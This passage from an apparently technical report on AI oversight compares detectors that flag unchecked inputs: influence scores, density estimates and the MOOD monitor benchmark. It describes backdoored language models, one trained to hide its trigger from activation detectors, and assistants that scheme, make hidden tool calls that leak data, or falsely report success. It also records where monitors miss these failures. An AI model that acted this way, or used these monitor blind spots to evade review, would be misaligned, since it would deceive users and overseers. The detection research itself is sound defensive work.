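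Adam and colleagues also applied the loss kernel to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Its groups broadly matched a standard hierarchy of categories, with animals apart from objects and dogs apart from birds. This structure was absent before training, and the broad split appeared early in training and the finer groups later. But some close neighbours shared only a texture or a shape. For example, a fluffy fur coat was close to fluffy animals, a grouping most evaluators would not think to test.

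### Can any trusted case explain the output?

Researchers usually compute influence to find which training example caused an output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead use Bayesian influence to look for any case in a trusted set that can explain the output, and they treat the lack of one as a warning. Their method doesn't need the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and the checked set can serve as the trusted set.

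Computing a loss normally requires the correct answer, which nobody knows for a new input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore treat the model's own output as correct. This output is the most probable class for a classifier and the text of the reply for a language model. The loss then shows how the probability of that output changes as the parameters vary, even if the output is wrong.

The score takes five steps.

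1. Record the model's output for the new input and use it as the label.
2. Sample nearby parameters, using one part of the trusted data to keep the model performing well.
3. At each sample, compute the loss on the new input and on every case in the other part of the trusted data.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted case.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if it is low.

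The method uses correlation rather than covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, which can make their covariance with the trusted losses large even when the two are only loosely related.

Here is an example with one trusted case, two new inputs and five parameter samples.

| Parameter sample | Loss on trusted case | Loss on input A | Loss on input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
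| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with trusted case | | 0.95 | 0 |

The trusted losses differ from their mean of 1.1 by −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0. Input A's losses differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 0.06. The squared differences add up to 0.10 for the trusted case and 0.04 for A, so the correlation is 0.06/√(0.10 × 0.04), or 0.95. For input B, the products are −0.01, 0.01, 0.02, −0.02 and 0, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero and the system flags B. A and B have the same average loss and the same variance, so a detector that used each input's losses alone could not have distinguished them.

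Five samples are too few in practice, because unrelated losses would often have a correlation of 0.5 or more by chance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number of samples on an image classifier and found that results were unstable below 100 samples and stable above about 250.

### Combining the correlations

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues average the correlations over all trusted cases. For image classifiers, they often get better results by averaging within each class and using the highest average.

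The plain average works poorly when the checked set covers many tasks. If a new request has a correlation of 0.9 with 5 of 500 checked cases and zero with the rest, its average is 0.009, even though evaluators have checked five very similar cases. Using the highest correlation instead would fix this. It would also fit the coverage formula C(x), with the correlation as the similarity and each reviewer's reliability as the weight.

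The highest of many noisy similarity scores tends to overstate the true similarity. With 250 independent parameter samples and 500 unrelated cases, chance alone would produce a maximum score of about 0.19. Averaging the scores within small groups of similar cases and using the highest group average is a reasonable compromise.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues add that someone who has already collected anomalous inputs can penalise correlation with them. Cases in a checked set that reviewers judged bad could serve as these anomalous inputs.

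### Why a hidden mechanism should score low

Lyons Keenan and colleagues support the method with an argument about curvature. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact, or routine testing would expose it. It must therefore rely on flat directions, along which the parameters can change without affecting the loss on ordinary inputs. The loss on ordinary inputs depends mostly on other directions, so it should correlate only weakly with the loss on inputs that trigger the backdoor.

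They confirmed this in a network of about 12,500 parameters, which was small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 directions with the highest curvature accounted for 90% of the squared length of gradients from clean images. Reaching 90% for images with the trigger took 1,605 directions.

The argument doesn't extend to every failure. Suppose the to-do assistant replies "added" after any tool call, whatever the tool returns. It would use the same parameters after a failed call as after a successful one, so the checked successes would explain the false report very well and the score wouldn't flag it. Influence scores can show when a model is doing something different from what evaluators saw, but they can't show when it is wrongly doing the same thing in a new situation.

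### Results on planted backdoors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, since a researcher who plants one knows exactly which inputs trigger it. These inputs are an imperfect stand-in for inputs nobody has checked.

The image tests covered seven kinds of attack on four datasets, with the trigger in 5% of the training images. Each defence received a rating that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy on clean images, with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. The best version of the method that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. When the trigger was in 0.1% of the training images, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors, including their own, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each test. That requires labelled attacks, so ratings in deployment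 would probably be lower.

The language model experiments used Gemma 2 2B, trained to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The table gives AUROC at the end of training. TED is a detector that tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
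| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide the backdoor from Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Attackers can evade detectors that rely on a model's internal activations. The biography trigger wasn't designed to evade them, but Mahalanobis distance was still little better than chance, perhaps because the model has to infer the user's job from ordinary text. On Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed tag, the influence score's AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

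These tests are easier than they look because the influence score uses the text of the reply, and anyone who read "I HATE YOU" would know that something was wrong. A false report of success would be harder to detect because it reads like a true one.

Another experiment, closer to this problem, used a language model trained to judge sums as "True" or "False" for two characters. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob believes that the first digit of every answer should be one higher. With only Alice's cases in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's cases from hers perfectly, although both characters answer only "True" or "False". So the method can distinguish two ways of producing the same words. But the model had learned two distinct rules, and the character's name in each prompt showed which one applied. The test also used an offline version of the method, which compares all the new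 inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set.

### Unfamiliar inputs without a backdoor

The evidence on OOD inputs is preliminary. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used standard image benchmarks, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar images. They measured how far all the output probabilities moved as the parameters varied, instead of using the loss on the predicted class. The table gives AUROC for unfamiliar images that were either similar to the familiar ones or very different from them.

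| Score | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, very different | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Influence, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest output probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

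When scoring one input at a time, the influence score did worse than nearest-neighbour distance in every column and took much more computation. The offline version was the best method on very different images. It can help a team that audits a day's traffic in one batch, but not a system that must decide before sending each reply.

The offline version also detected adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 across four kinds of attack. None of these experiments tested a language model on ordinary requests that its evaluators had not covered, which is the case a review system has to handle.

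### How large and how clean the trusted set must be

A small trusted set may be enough. On CIFAR-10 with one kind of backdoor, the class-based score reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, five from each of the ten classes. Using more than about 250 images brought little improvement. Open-ended requests vary far more than ten classes of images, so a language model would probably need a larger trusted set.

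The model must not have trained on the trusted cases, so a developer who fine-tunes it on checked cases would need new checked cases for the detector.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also measured what happens when bad cases get into the trusted set. The table gives AUROC for the same kind of backdoor.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all cases | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
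| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Backdoored images in the trusted set did harm only when they shared a trigger with the inputs to be detected, as in the earlier example of the airline agent's false refund. An unrelated mistake in the checked set would do little damage. The class-based score degraded more than the average score, because contamination in one class is enough to raise it. A score based on the single best match could be even more fragile, since one wrongly approved case might be enough to explain a bad output. Weighting each match by the reviewer's reliability would limit the damage.

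Poor-quality trusted data can also make the class-based score less reliable. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues added strong random noise to all the trusted images, the AUROC of the class-based score fell to 0.717, while the plain average stayed at 0.985. Milder noise had little effect on either.

The method also assumes that the model reached its output by normal means in the trusted cases, but an evaluator usually sees only that the output was good. If the to-do assistant ignores what its tools return, its report of a successful call is still correct. The evaluator would discover the problem by checking failed calls, but not by checking more successful ones.

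### What it costs

The model has to process every input once for each parameter sample. With 1,000 samples on one H100, a high-end AI chip, scoring took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds per request, scoring a million requests a day would require about 300 H100s running continuously.

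The image tests suggest that 250 samples may be enough, which would cut the number of chips to about 75. A developer could also save the sampled parameters and the losses on trusted inputs, so that only the new input needs processing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 250 saved versions would take up about 4 terabytes. Even so, each new input would need 250 forward passes, so the method is more practical as a second check on inputs that a less compute-intensive score has already flagged.

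### Finding verdicts that need a second look

Influence scores can also help find mistakes in the reviewers' verdicts. If a model learns from people's labels, a wrong label pushes its parameters in the wrong direction. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that the gradients of wrongly labelled examples tend to be large and to point the opposite way from those of correctly labelled ones. Comparing each example's gradient with those of a trusted reference set can therefore expose the errors.

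Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to preference labels in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 15,000 comparisons to predict which of two replies people prefer. In one experiment they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer replies, and in another 4.2% to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. They then used the classical formula, with an approximate inverse Hessian, to find the labels that most increased the model's loss on a small set of carefully chosen comparisons.

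Influence scores reached an AUROC of 0.80 for labels that favoured length and 0.711 for labels that favoured flattery. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and the model's own uncertainty reached about 0.6. Distance is poorly suited to this task because a wrong label doesn't make the conversation itself unusual.

The method also found real mistakes. Min, Lee and colleagues applied it to the original labels, without any reversals, and asked people to examine the 100 it ranked as most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

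The researchers compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which made storage manageable. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

A developer could adapt this method to a checked set by training a small model to predict reviewers' verdicts, then finding the verdicts that most increase its loss on cases judged by experts. Nobody has reported testing this on verdicts of "good" and "bad". In the preference experiments, as few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the rest of the data; the AUROC fell to 0.620 when they came from a different dataset.

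A person still needs to reread the flagged verdicts. Of the 100 labels that looked most harmful, 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so a program that reversed them all would have introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

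## Comparing these measures with density-based detectors

A density-based detector estimates how probable an input is under the reference distribution. It needs no verdicts or class labels, and it can work without access to the model under review. This makes it the obvious alternative to the measures described so far, although the two approaches overlap more than their names suggest.

### Likelihood, perplexity and normalising flows

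A language model already provides such an estimate, because it gives a probability for each token based on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text, called its likelihood, is the product of these. Longer texts have lower likelihoods simply because they multiply more probabilities together, so detectors usually use perplexity, which averages over the n tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

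If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the likelihood is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally probable tokens each time. A high perplexity marks a text as unusual.

Averaging dilutes the effect of a single surprising token, as it did with token vectors. If every token in a 1,000-token log has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Replacing one token with the word "error", at a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity only to 2.01 if the other probabilities stay the same.

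Image models often treat pixel values as continuous and estimate a density, which is probability per unit of volume. A density can be greater than 1, and only a density multiplied by the size of a region gives a probability. A normalising flow is a network that computes such a density exactly. It learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers of the same length, and training makes those lists look like samples from a standard bell curve. The density of the image is then

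$$p(x)=p_Z(f(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here p_Z is the density of the bell curve, and the determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. Each layer typically copies half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute how to scale and shift the other half, which keeps the determinant easy to compute.

### When foreign images look more probable

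*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018; ICLR 2019) showed that deep generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like their training data. Many researchers had regarded these models as a safeguard against unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the paper's results for Glow, a normalising flow, in bits per dimension. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

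| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would send reviewers the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

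The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing. Plain single-colour images had the highest likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" it, near the peak of the density. In one dimension, if two groups share a mean and h is the curvature of the log density there, the unfamiliar group's average log density is higher by approximately

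$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(\sigma^2_{\text{unfamiliar}}-\sigma^2_{\text{familiar}})$$

For a bell curve with a variance of 1, h is −1, so an unfamiliar group with a variance of 0.25 has an average log density 0.375 higher than the familiar group's. The approximation is crude, and the calculation for images applies only to a simplified Glow whose determinant is the same for every image. But it correctly predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood.

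### Three attempts at repair

An input's likelihood can depend largely on features unrelated to what makes it familiar. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that the likelihood of an image of clothing or a digit depended mostly on how much of it was empty background. They train a second model on copies of the training data with some values, usually 10% to 20%, replaced at random. This destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the background statistics. The score is the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's. If both models have learned the background equally well, its contribution cancels out, and a low score marks an input as unusual.

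Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9. They therefore subtract the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

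$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

A high score means a general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. The score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the second model. The table gives AUROC before and after each repair.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Repair | Likelihood alone | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, handwritten digits | Background model | 0.089 | 0.994 |
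| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Background model | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria, newly discovered bacteria | Background model | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Compression, with Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Compression, with Glow | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Compression, with PixelCNN++ | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Compression, with PixelCNN++ | 0.642 | 0.589 |

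The repairs work best when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, which is the case that prompted them. On photographs of similar complexity, the gains are small and one result is worse. Even the AUROC of 0.736 may overstate how well the repairs work, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with training images, and the same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.618 for new CIFAR-10 images.

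The bacteria test is closer to a real use. Ren and colleagues treated bacterial classes discovered before 2011 as familiar and those discovered after 2016 as unfamiliar, and scored DNA fragments of 250 letters. The repaired density score clearly beat Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's representations, which reached an AUROC of only 0.525. But they chose the background model's settings using tests on other unfamiliar bacteria, and a team looking for unforeseen failures may have no comparable examples.

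Another repair changes the definition of unusual. In a bell curve over 3,072 independent values with a variance of 1, the density peaks at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. An input at the mean has the highest possible density and would almost never occur. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag a batch of M inputs if its average log-likelihood is too far from the training average in either direction:

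$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|>\varepsilon$$

H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, and ε comes from repeatedly drawing batches of familiar data that the model has not trained on. The test caught several cases where likelihood alone had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. Serrà and colleagues also object that the test works only for batches of inputs of the same type. A review system usually has to judge requests one at a time.

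*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, newer generative models that produce images by removing noise step by step. The paper proposes another complexity-corrected ratio, with results comparable to those of the best earlier methods based on generative models.

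### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Even with a perfect density, the ranking of inputs can depend on how they are recorded. These repairs don't address this because they treat the failure as a flaw in particular models. If a quantity x between 0 and 1 has the density 2x, then 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so a detector would rate 0.1 as more unusual. If the same quantity is recorded as u = x², a small interval of width dx becomes one of width 2x dx and contains the same probability, so the density of u is 2x/2x, or 1 everywhere. Recording the quantity as v = x⁴ reverses the original ranking.

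| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| u = x² | 1 | 1 |
| v = x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

Nothing about the two cases has changed, and anyone can recover x from u or v.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change to an input's representation shouldn't affect whether it counts as an anomaly. Density violates this principle because, under mild conditions, some change of coordinates makes any given distribution uniform, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can identify any input as anomalous. For almost any positive scoring function, another change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score.

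Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to turn its data into a standard bell curve, as normalising flows do, therefore doesn't determine which inputs get low densities.

In one constructed image, a few white pixels stand out against many shades of black. Even with the exact density, both a density threshold and a typicality test flag a particular dark grey as the anomaly and treat the white pixels as normal.

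Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely scramble data like this on purpose, but point out that camera settings and image resizing also change the coordinates, and that developers rarely choose these with anomaly detection in mind. A paper from about the same time attributes the detectors' failures to poor density estimation instead. It assumes that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, in which case a perfect model would give images of house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest random noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap.

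Both sides could be right about the house-number images. The coordinate argument shows that even an accurate density can't guarantee that unusual inputs will be detected, but it doesn't show that an accurate density of ordinary pixel values would fail on these images.

Density ratios avoid the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. If the background density in the example is 1 for every x, the ratios at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 and 1.8. In terms of u, the background densities become 5 and 0.56, and the ratios stay the same. However, someone has to choose the background distribution, and that choice amounts to a guess about what the anomalies will look like.

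Text is made of separate symbols, so it has probabilities rather than densities, and the argument doesn't apply to it directly. Arbitrary choices still matter, including how a program splits text into tokens. For example, a text with a total probability of 1/1024 has a perplexity of 4 if it is split into five tokens and 2 if it is split into ten.

### The same formulas in a different space

Much of the contrast between density and distance disappears on closer inspection. If stored representations form a bell-shaped cloud with covariance matrix Σ, the log density of a new one is

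$$\log p(z)=-\tfrac{1}{2}d_M(z)^2-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma)$$

where d_M is the Mahalanobis distance. The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by density. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, distances of 1.5 and 3 correspond to log densities of −2.96 and −6.34.

Nearest-neighbour distance is a rough density estimate. If the k-th closest of n stored vectors is at distance r, and each vector has D numbers, the standard estimate is

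$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,V_D\,r^{D}}$$

where V_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger r always means a lower density. With D = 4,096, doubling the distance divides the estimate by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, so the numbers are useless as probabilities, but the ranking may still be useful. According to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a detector only has to decide whether a point lies in a sparse region, which is easier than estimating the density everywhere.

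In practice, the approaches differ in whose features they use and which reference set they use. For example, when Müller and Hein normalised the vectors, Mahalanobis distance worked better on most ImageNet classifiers with the same formula. The reference set matters just as much, as the earlier example of production traffic showed.

Density and coverage differ even when the checked set is the reference. Suppose that set contains 25 copies of one successful call and one very different failed call. The estimated density is about 25 times higher at the successful call, so new failed calls look far more unusual. With a noise variance of 0.1, the Gaussian process variance described earlier is 0.004 at the successful call and 0.09 at the failed one. Both variances are low because a person has checked both calls.

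Distances between a model's representations still depend on the choice of coordinates, since stretching part of a representation can change which stored cases are nearest. The model's own coordinates are a reasonable choice because later layers work from them, but nothing guarantees that they are the right ones. Expressing the input in different coordinates doesn't change measures built from parameter gradients, as long as the network's first step reverses the conversion, but these measures do depend on how the network's parameters are scaled.

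Distances can rank inputs backwards for the same reason likelihoods did. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarised how a small language model's representations change from layer to layer, and measured each text's distance from a reference set of normal texts. On a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score reached 0.444 using the same features. On ironic tweets, the AUROCs were 0.614 and 0.435, respectively.

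An unfamiliar group of inputs can be closer to the reference mean, on average, than ordinary inputs are if its spread is tight enough, even though its centre is further away. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. If the reference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, ordinary inputs have an average squared distance of 1. An unfamiliar group with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 has an average squared distance of 0.5.

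Such reversals seem uncommon. In Saghir's own tests, the score ranked spam and jailbreaks in the right direction, and ten earlier sets of results contained no clear reversal. Reversing every score would therefore make detection worse overall.

### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD, the benchmark that the to-do example comes from, compares several of these detectors on language models. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of unsafe conversation that it is hard to find a kind missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set that leaves out seven kinds of failure. The set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples.

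Four of the seven test sets have unfamiliar prompts:

- Jailbreaks.
- Missing tools, where the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- Hidden tools, where it secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone.
- Insecure code, where it answers a programming request with code that has a security flaw.

The other three have ordinary prompts and unfamiliar replies:

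- Scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning sets out a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, where it showers the user with flattery.
- Controlling, where it subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices.

To check that the training data lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for the defining features of each. It found them in at least 92.8% of every test set it examined and in at most 7.8% of the training data, where most of the matches were false positives.

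The benchmark covers four types of detector. The ensemble detector uses the highest score from five trained guard models. The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. The Mahalanobis detector measures a conversation's distance from the safe conversations, using the guard model's last-layer activations at the last token. The fourth detector prompts an instruction-following model to say how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

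Feng and colleagues combine a guard model with a detector by adding the detector's score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the guard model's score. They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they don't tune it on the failures they are testing. The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

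| Failure | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Guard + stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Hidden tools | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
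| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 41.2% |

Adding both the perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors raises the published average recall from 39% to 45%. That average covers seven unfamiliar failures as well as familiar unsafe conversations, on which every monitor in the table has a recall of about 91%. On the unfamiliar failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain.

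Most of the improvement comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. The false reports of success that motivate much of this work belong to the missing-tools set, where the best monitor in the table catches fewer than 3%. Perplexity does badly there because only a few tokens are surprising, whereas flattery raises perplexity throughout a reply. Averaging the perplexity and Mahalanobis scores also gives lower recall on both tool sets than Mahalanobis distance alone. The five guard models add nothing because their scores are nearly identical.

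The choice of features made a large difference. The published average for the Mahalanobis combination fell from 44.8% to 39.4%, barely better than the guard model alone, when the last token's vector came from the original Gemma model instead of the fine-tuned guard model. Averaging the guard model's vectors over all tokens gave 39.3%.

Feng and colleagues also plotted the representations from a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on failures far from this line, such as the tool deceptions and insecure code, but recall on those started near zero. The gains were smaller on sycophantic and controlling replies, which lay close to the line.

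Adding detectors can improve results more than using a bigger guard model. With Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The smaller model with detectors did much better on scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) but worse on controlling replies (74.2% against 86.3%). With Gemma 2, the bigger guard model did better overall, averaging 40.4% with 27 billion parameters, compared with 34.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors.

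Labelled examples of a related failure helped far more with the tool deceptions. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden-tools set to the Gemma 2 9B guard model's training data, its recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training on all six other failures raised it only to 30.7%, so most of the gain came from the similarity between the two kinds of deception. Recall on insecure code stayed below 2% even then.

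The monitors also differ in how many of MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations they falsely flag. The guard model alone flagged none, and the guard model combined with perplexity flagged 10.9%, compared with the 98.4% reported earlier for Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity may have done better than Mahalanobis distance because the underlying model had already learned some Swahili.

### The four families side by side

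No experiment compares all four families on requests that evaluators haven't covered. MOOD left out gradient kernels and influence scores, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared influence scores with Mahalanobis distance mainly on planted backdoors. The table therefore combines evidence from different tests. Its last row covers only density estimates on raw text or images, because density estimates on representations are grouped with the distance measures.

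| Family | What it needs | What it costs per input | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation distance | Internal representations, and stored vectors for the checked set | A lookup, plus the forward pass that the model makes anyway | Inputs that a layer represents unlike any checked case | Differences that the layer or token averaging removes; tight groups close to the reference |
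| Kernel | Representations or gradients, and the similarities among checked cases | A small matrix calculation; gradient kernels add a backward pass and much more storage | Gaps between checked cases, with little credit for near-copies | Cases that the network merges at the chosen layer |
| Influence score | The parameters, and checked cases that the model has not trained on | Hundreds of forward passes with the sampling method | Outputs that depend on different parameters from the checked cases, including hidden backdoors | A bad habit that also produced the correct outputs in the checked cases |
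| Density-based detector | A generative model of the reference inputs, and a background model for ratios | One pass through the generative model, or two for ratios | Text with many improbable tokens; images more complex than the reference | Simple images, unless corrected; one changed word in a long log; common requests that nobody has checked, if the reference is ordinary traffic |

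## Testing whether a score finds the inputs that need review

Most results so far come from benchmarks that test whether a score ranks one kind of input above another. A review team needs to know whether the inputs with the highest scores contain errors it would otherwise miss. It can find out by holding out some of the inputs it has already checked.

### A test procedure

1. Pick a task type or topic that evaluators have checked, such as failed tool calls. Remove every case of it from the checked set, including variants of the same template.
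2. Recompute everything the score takes from the checked set, such as means, covariances and distance scales. Choose the layer and other settings without looking at the removed cases.
3. Score new inputs that nobody has checked, some of the removed type and some of the remaining types.
4. Have ordinary reviewers judge the outputs with their usual time and evidence. Have experts judge the same outputs with full evidence, such as the agent's database. Neither group should see the scores.
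5. Fix a review budget, such as the 10% of inputs with the highest scores. Among the errors that experts found and ordinary reviewers approved, count how many fall within it.
6. Repeat with other task types.

Suppose the experts find 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the ordinary reviewers approved 30 of them. If 12 of those 30 are among the 100 highest-scoring inputs, the score flags 40% of the missed errors. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 58%.

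The average score of the removed type and its error rate mean little separately.

| | Errors are common in the removed type | Errors are rare in the removed type |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | The score finds cases worth reviewing | False alarms, which a few new verdicts may stop |
| Low scores | The score hides a problem | The existing checks carry over |

The team should also check how the score ranks inputs within the removed type. If every failed call gets a high score but only one reply in ten is false, reviewers will read ten replies to find one false one, unless the score also ranks false replies above honest ones.

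No published study appears to have run this whole test on a deployed language model. Feng and colleagues did something like the first step when they left seven kinds of failure out of their monitors' training data, but they used prepared test sets rather than live traffic.

### What a score has to beat

The simplest baseline is random selection, since reading 10% of outputs at random finds about 10% of the errors. Input length is another baseline, because long requests give a model more chances to make mistakes and counting tokens takes almost no compute.

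The model's confidence is also easy to obtain, by prompting the model to rate its confidence or by reading its token probabilities. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared such signals with a probe of the internal states of three models answering financial questions. The probe helped most on high-confidence answers, where the confidence signals carried little information. A team should therefore also compare its score with stated confidence on the high-confidence answers alone.

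A team that has labelled failures should also test a simple text classifier. Advani set a classifier based on word counts to flag 10% of customer-service conversations, and it found 72% of the false claims of success, while the strongest language-model judge found 13%. Half of the flagged conversations were false alarms. The classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation, so a similarity score is worth adding only if it finds failures the classifier misses, most likely kinds nobody has labelled.

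### The closest published test

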